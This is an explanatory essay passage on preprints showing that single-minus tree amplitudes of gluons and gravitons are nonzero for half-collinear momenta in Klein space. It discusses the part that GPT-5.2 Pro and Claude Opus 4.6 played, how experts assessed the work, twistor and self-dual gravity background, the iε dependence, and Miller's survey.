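Krys, a former doctoral student who spent four years on scattering amplitudes, assesses both papers favourably in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He estimates that extending the gluon result to gravity would take leading researchers at least weeks of concentrated work, and possibly months, because the two theories differ deeply and call for different theorems. He says he understands about 90 percent of the gluon paper but only about 30 percent of the graviton paper, so his estimate for gravity is less secure than his judgement of the gluon work.

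The physicists' second prompt already contained the unordered sum and the squared bracket, the two changes that cause all the later differences, and the model did not derive the graviton recursion. Krys therefore understates the physicists' part when he describes them as essentially handing the first paper to the model and asking for a version for gravity.

For the gluon paper, Krys credits the physicists alone with finding the loophole in the textbook proof and says he would never have looked for it himself. He later put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, which found the loophole only after a hint. The proof of the gluon formula impressed him most, and he put his own chance of finding it without strong assistance below 5 percent.

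Strominger also spoke favourably in his interview with the Harvard Gazette, which concerns only the gluon paper. He expects AI to let scientists do more, provided they "retool".

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is more reserved and likewise assesses only the gluon paper. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with a formula that the physicists had not found, and calls this a meaningful step beyond earlier work in which a model carried out calculations under close supervision. But it describes the contribution as pattern recognition in symbolic expressions, which suits language models well. The physicists had chosen the problem and the half-collinear momenta, and earlier work on twistor space had suggested this approach. In Anthropic's view, the paper would have been interesting even without the short formula, because the main result is that the amplitude is nonzero.

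The point about choosing the problem applies even more strongly to the graviton paper, because the model received both a problem and a worked example of how to solve it. "Pattern recognition" describes the graviton work less well. For gluons, GPT-5.2 Pro could guess a general formula from a list of worked-out amplitudes. For gravitons it had only the recursion, and when it did guess from general features, it was wrong. The product formula came from a derivation that mostly followed the gluon paper step by step. The outlier condition had no counterpart in that paper, so it is the clearest case in the transcript of the model supplying its own idea, though it did so in reply to a well-aimed question.

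## What the nonzero amplitudes mean for physics

Both preprints connect their result to a puzzle about the self-dual theories, the restricted versions of gauge theory and gravity whose equations govern how positive-helicity particles merge. Tree amplitudes are supposed to contain the same information as the classical theory. The self-dual theories have a rich set of classical solutions, yet their tree amplitudes appeared to stop at three particles. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues write that single-minus amplitudes "potentially" resolve this puzzle. In the graviton paper, they raise the same puzzle for gravity and offer their amplitudes as the answer.

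### Penrose's solutions

In empty space, the curvature of spacetime splits into two halves. For weak gravitational waves, one half describes positive helicity and the other negative helicity. A self-dual spacetime has only the positive half, and Miller shows that any such spacetime satisfies Einstein's equations for empty space.

In 1976, Roger Penrose found a general way to construct these spacetimes. He described each one by a twistor space, a three-dimensional complex space made by gluing together two overlapping pieces. Flat spacetime corresponds to one standard gluing. Changing the gluing slightly, in a way that preserves a certain notion of area, gives a curved self-dual spacetime. One can choose the gluing function freely, and the resulting spacetime automatically satisfies Einstein's equations. The functions that change the gluing form the algebra $Lw_{1+\infty}$, so this symmetry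 produces the curved solutions from flat spacetime. Richard Ward found a similar construction for self-dual gluon fields in 1977.

The same solutions also have a description closer to Feynman diagrams. In suitable coordinates, a single function $\phi$ determines the whole metric and obeys one equation, Plebański's second heavenly equation. With the coupling constant absorbed into $\phi$, it reads

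$$\Box\phi=\phi_{uu}\,\phi_{ww}-\phi_{uw}^2 .$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are two of the four coordinates, subscripts denote derivatives, and $\Box$ is the wave operator, which gives zero for any wave that travels freely at the speed of light.

### From a classical field to an amplitude

A single plane wave solves this equation exactly because the two terms on the right cancel. The sum of two plane waves does not solve it, because their cross terms add up to the square of an antisymmetric product of the two momenta ($[12]$ in the frame used here). The field therefore needs a correction that oscillates with the combined momentum, with coefficient $[12]^2/p_{12}^2$ up to a sign. This correction is the two-graviton term in the Berends-Giele recursion.

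Inserting each correction into the right-hand side produces further corrections. The term that combines all the waves in a set $S$ has coefficient $\mathcal F_S$, the sum of all their merging diagrams. The recursion therefore solves the classical field equation order by order.

Miller derives the general relation between classical fields and amplitudes in an appendix, using a simpler theory with one scalar field. When Planck's constant goes to zero, only tree diagrams remain, and the quantum sum over all possible fields reduces to the classical solution. To get an amplitude, one multiplies the coefficient $\mathcal F_S$ by $P_S^2$ and takes the limit as $P_S^2$ goes to zero.

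This last step selects the resonant case. The right-hand side of the field equation acts like a force driving the field. If the combined momentum has $P_S^2\neq0$, the force is off resonance, and the field responds only where the original waves overlap. If $P_S^2=0$, the force matches a freely travelling wave and can create a new one, whose strength is set by the amplitude.

The new wave has positive helicity, like the waves that produce it. It appears as the minus particle in the amplitude only because the convention of treating every particle as outgoing reverses the wave's momentum and helicity. An amplitude with one negative-helicity label therefore belongs to a theory of positive-helicity waves.

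### What half-collinear waves add

For generic momenta, the total driving term is $P_S^2\,\mathrm T_S$, where $\mathrm T_S$ is the sum over spanning trees. The driving term vanishes at resonance, so the waves pass through one another without creating new ones. But $\mathrm T_S$ is not zero, and the field can be complicated where the waves overlap. Rich classical solutions are therefore compatible, to some extent, with vanishing amplitudes. The puzzle is serious only if one expects amplitudes, which describe waves far from where they interact, to encode the entire solution.

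In a related example, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* gives a closed formula for tree-level boundary correlators of self-dual gluons in anti-de Sitter space, with two plus gluons and any number of minus gluons. These correlators are the counterparts of amplitudes in that curved spacetime, and they are nonzero for generic momenta. The flat-space amplitude is the coefficient of the correlator's singularity at zero total energy. With more than three gluons, the correlators have no such singularity, so the flat-space amplitude is zero. The self-dual theory therefore has nontrivial tree-level dynamics that do not appear in the flat-space amplitudes.

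Half-collinear waves, unlike generic ones, all share the same $\lambda$, so one can choose coordinates in which they depend only on $u$ and $w$. Any function of $u$ and $w$ alone satisfies the free wave equation $\Box\phi=0$. The nonlinear terms on the right-hand side are generally nonzero and also depend only on $u$ and $w$, so they drive the field exactly at resonance. The resulting correction grows in proportion to another coordinate as the waves travel. This growth is the classical counterpart of the diverging propagators.

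A realistic wave packet covers a continuous range of momenta, and only an infinitely small fraction of them are exactly half-collinear. The delta functions in the amplitude give this fraction a finite weight. In Klein space, suitable packets of positive-helicity waves can therefore create new waves at every order, even though the amplitude is zero for almost every choice of individual momenta.

The new amplitudes refute the claim that tree amplitudes stop at three particles, which was half of the puzzle. It is less clear whether they contain all of Penrose's solutions, and neither preprint reconstructs one of his spacetimes from amplitudes. Instead, Guevara and colleagues point out that $Lw_{1+\infty}$ generates the amplitudes from the three-graviton amplitude, just as it generates the classical solutions from flat spacetime. So far, this works for amplitudes only in the region with one outlier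 and under the assumptions of the symmetry derivation, whereas Penrose's construction has no such restriction. A full resolution would have to show how to recover a general self-dual spacetime from the amplitudes.

### How much depends on the $i\epsilon$

The nonzero amplitudes also depend on how one treats a propagator when its denominator vanishes. The four-particle case shows this most clearly. With the square brackets fixed, the differences between the $z$'s have two independent values, and the condition $p_n^2=0$ leaves only one free variable, $t$. Each diagram then contributes a constant $a_i$ divided by a multiple $c_it$ of this variable, and

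$$\sum_i\frac{a_i}{c_it+i\epsilon}=\Big(\sum_i\frac{a_i}{c_i}\Big)\mathrm{PV}\,\frac1t-i\pi\Big(\sum_i\frac{a_i}{|c_i|}\Big)\delta(t).$$

The first sum is zero, which is the usual cancellation for generic momenta. The second sum contains absolute values and need not vanish. The four-particle amplitude would be zero even for half-collinear momenta if the propagators used principal values, and it would change sign with $-i\epsilon$ instead of $+i\epsilon$.

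In ordinary spacetime, physicists use $+i\epsilon$ because it makes positive-energy waves travel forward in time and negative-energy waves travel backward. This justification is weaker in Klein signature, which has two time directions, because rotating one into the other can change the sign of a particle's energy. Guevara and colleagues use the standard prescription and mention that other physicists have considered alternatives in Klein signature.

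Brandhuber and colleagues stress that the delta-function terms follow from the Feynman rules and so are not optional. This is correct if one accepts the standard $i\epsilon$ as part of those rules. The agreement with anti-de Sitter space does not independently test that choice, because the four-gluon calculation in *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* inserts the same $i\epsilon$ into the flat-space limit.

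### Klein space, complex momenta and experiments

Signature also determines whether curved self-dual classical solutions can be real. Miller explains that the Hodge star, the operation that defines the two halves of the curvature, multiplies them by $+1$ and $-1$ in Klein signature but by $i$ and $-i$ in ordinary spacetime. A real field can therefore be self-dual in Klein space, whereas in ordinary spacetime every curved self-dual solution has a complex metric. The amplitudes and the real waves they describe thus both exist in Klein signature, which is not the signature of our universe.

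The result is less settled for complex momenta. In a footnote to the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues say only that they believe the amplitudes exist there and that the continuation remains to be understood. Brandhuber and colleagues regard the ordinary amplitude as zero there, but they also consider a complex version of the delta functions in which the factors that produce signs in Klein space cancel. The stripped gluon amplitude would then be the same constant, $-1$, 0 or $+1$, for all half-collinear momenta. They list the value of this constant for an arbitrary number of gluons as an open question.

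The result doesn't change any experimental prediction, either by adding a new kind of graviton scattering or by correcting a known rate. In ordinary spacetime, real particles cannot be half-collinear with nonzero square brackets. Brandhuber and colleagues state that the new amplitudes do not contribute to cross sections, the quantities that collider experiments measure.

An amplitude can be useful even if no real particles in our spacetime can have the required momenta. Brandhuber and colleagues give the three-particle amplitudes as an example, which also need complex momenta or Klein space. BCFW recursion uses them to build every tree amplitude of the theory, including those that describe real collisions. The single-minus amplitudes with four or more particles do not yet have a comparable use. BCFW recursion already gives the correct amplitudes for generic momenta without them.

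Self-dual gravity is a simplified model. It has no infinities and no diagrams with more than one loop, which makes a complete solution conceivable. But Miller notes that it is not unitary, meaning its probabilities do not add up to one, as those of a physical quantum theory must. Guevara and colleagues hope that solving self-dual gravity may help with Einstein gravity, which contains the same single-minus tree amplitudes.

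### Miller's survey of the self-dual theories

Miller's *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, a survey of more than 100 pages from August 2026, incorporates the new result as a correction in a footnote. The abstract still describes the one-loop all-plus amplitudes as the only nontrivial ones in self-dual gravity, and the overview table gives the single-minus tree amplitudes as zero except for three particles. The footnote, in the introduction, explains that these amplitudes are "not identically zero but are instead distributional" in Klein signature.

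The footnote describes the amplitudes as living on a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional constraint of momentum conservation. This makes sense if it refers to the plane containing the momenta. Half-collinear momenta all have the form $\lambda\tilde\lambda_i$ with the same $\lambda$, so they lie in a common two-dimensional plane, where momentum conservation has only two components. The set of allowed momenta is not itself two-dimensional, because its dimension grows with the number of particles.

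Later in the survey, Miller follows his proof of the vanishing with the half-collinear loophole and treats the three-particle amplitude as a special case of it. He does not recompute the new amplitudes, so his account supports the logic of the loophole but is not an independent check of the formulas. He is not a complete outsider, since he wrote the 2025 paper on the $Lw_{1+\infty}$ Ward identity with Guevara and Elizabeth Himwich.

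The survey explains why a result about self-dual gravity also holds in Einstein gravity. In light-cone gauge, self-dual gravity has a single vertex, with two plus lines and one minus line. Einstein gravity has infinitely many more vertices, each with at least two minus lines. Attaching a vertex to a tree diagram uses up one plus end and one minus end, so a vertex with two or more minus lines adds at least one external minus particle. A tree diagram with only one external minus particle therefore cannot contain any of the extra vertices. This argument doesn't depend on the momenta, so it also holds when they are half-collinear.

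Miller argues that one-loop all-plus amplitudes are ratios of brackets, without logarithms or similar functions, because cutting the loop always leaves at least one tree amplitude that vanishes. This argument still holds for generic external momenta, even though some single-minus trees are nonzero. If a half-collinear tree contains two or more of the original external particles, their angle brackets must be zero, which is not the case for generic momenta. Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the new tree amplitudes nevertheless leave some trace in the known one-loop results, but do not answer the question.

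Even at one loop, self-dual gravity is not fully understood. In 1998, Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon, Maxim Perelstein and Joel Rozowsky proposed the best-known formula for the theory's all-plus amplitudes with any number of gravitons. Miller reports that it is still a conjecture. Miller, Guevara and Himwich are preparing a paper on loop integrals in the self-dual theories.

### Supersymmetric versions

Besides the two preprints, Miller cites one other work on half-collinear amplitudes, a March 2026 paper by Brandhuber and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London. The gluon paper had announced a supersymmetric extension, but this one came from a different group. They did most of the calculations with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and confirmed the results themselves.

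Supersymmetry relates particles of different spin. In $\mathcal N=4$ super Yang-Mills theory, gluons have partners with spin ½ and spin 0, and one expression, a superamplitude, contains the amplitudes for all of them. Brandhuber and colleagues show that these amplitudes share one stripped amplitude in the frame used here, so the gluon calculation also determines the amplitudes for the partners.

Brandhuber and colleagues' main result concerns dual superconformal symmetry, a symmetry of this theory that is not visible in the Feynman diagrams. The standard proof that tree amplitudes have this symmetry relies on BCFW recursion, which misses the half-collinear terms, so they prove it separately for the single-minus superamplitudes with any number of particles. They also test the Grassmannian integral, a geometric formula for amplitudes. It reproduces the delta functions and the prefactor but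 not the stripped amplitude, which jumps between whole numbers.

For gravity, the corresponding superamplitude in $\mathcal N=8$ supergravity agrees with the known three-particle result, but for larger numbers of particles its construction uses the stripped amplitudes from the graviton paper. The change from signs to absolute values is reminiscent of the double copy, a method that builds gravity amplitudes from pairs of gauge-theory amplitudes, but the two copies have not been identified.

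### Earlier hints and other announced extensions

The idea that single-minus amplitudes might have a nonzero part is older than the preprints. In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues credit the hint, which came from twistor space, to Edward Witten's 2003 paper on gauge theory as a string theory. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* describes the February gluon paper as confirming an existing conjecture that the amplitude is nonzero on a smaller set of momenta. The gluon paper's advance was to calculate the amplitude there and show that it is nonzero for any number of gluons.

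The gluon paper also announced several extensions, some of which have appeared:

| Announced extension | What has appeared |
|---|---|
| Gravitons | The March preprint by Guevara and colleagues |
| Supersymmetric versions | Superamplitudes for gluons and gravitons by Brandhuber and colleagues |
| A general gluon formula outside the decay region | The sum over planar trees in Guevara's *Gluons and Knots* |
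| Action of $Lw_{1+\infty}$ | A derivation for gravitons in the region with one outlier, by Guevara and colleagues |
| Action of the S-algebra, the counterpart of $Lw_{1+\infty}$ for gluons | Not in any of the three works that Miller cites |
| Amplitudes in celestial holography | Announced in the gluon paper, but not worked out in any of the three works |

Celestial holography is an attempt to describe scattering with a theory on the boundary of spacetime. Miller notes that such a description of the self-dual theories has needed loops to be nontrivial, because their tree amplitudes were zero. Half-collinear amplitudes could give the description nonzero tree amplitudes to reproduce. In Klein space, these amplitudes correspond to particles that all reach the boundary along the same null line. According to Guevara and colleagues, converting some of the gluon amplitudes to the variables of celestial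 holography gives Lauricella functions, which generalize the hypergeometric function to several variables.

*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, which Strominger co-authored, leaves the gravitational case for later, so it checks the flat-space limit only for three and four gluons. Miller's bibliography, which usually includes journal references for published papers, listed none for either preprint or the supersymmetric paper in August 2026.
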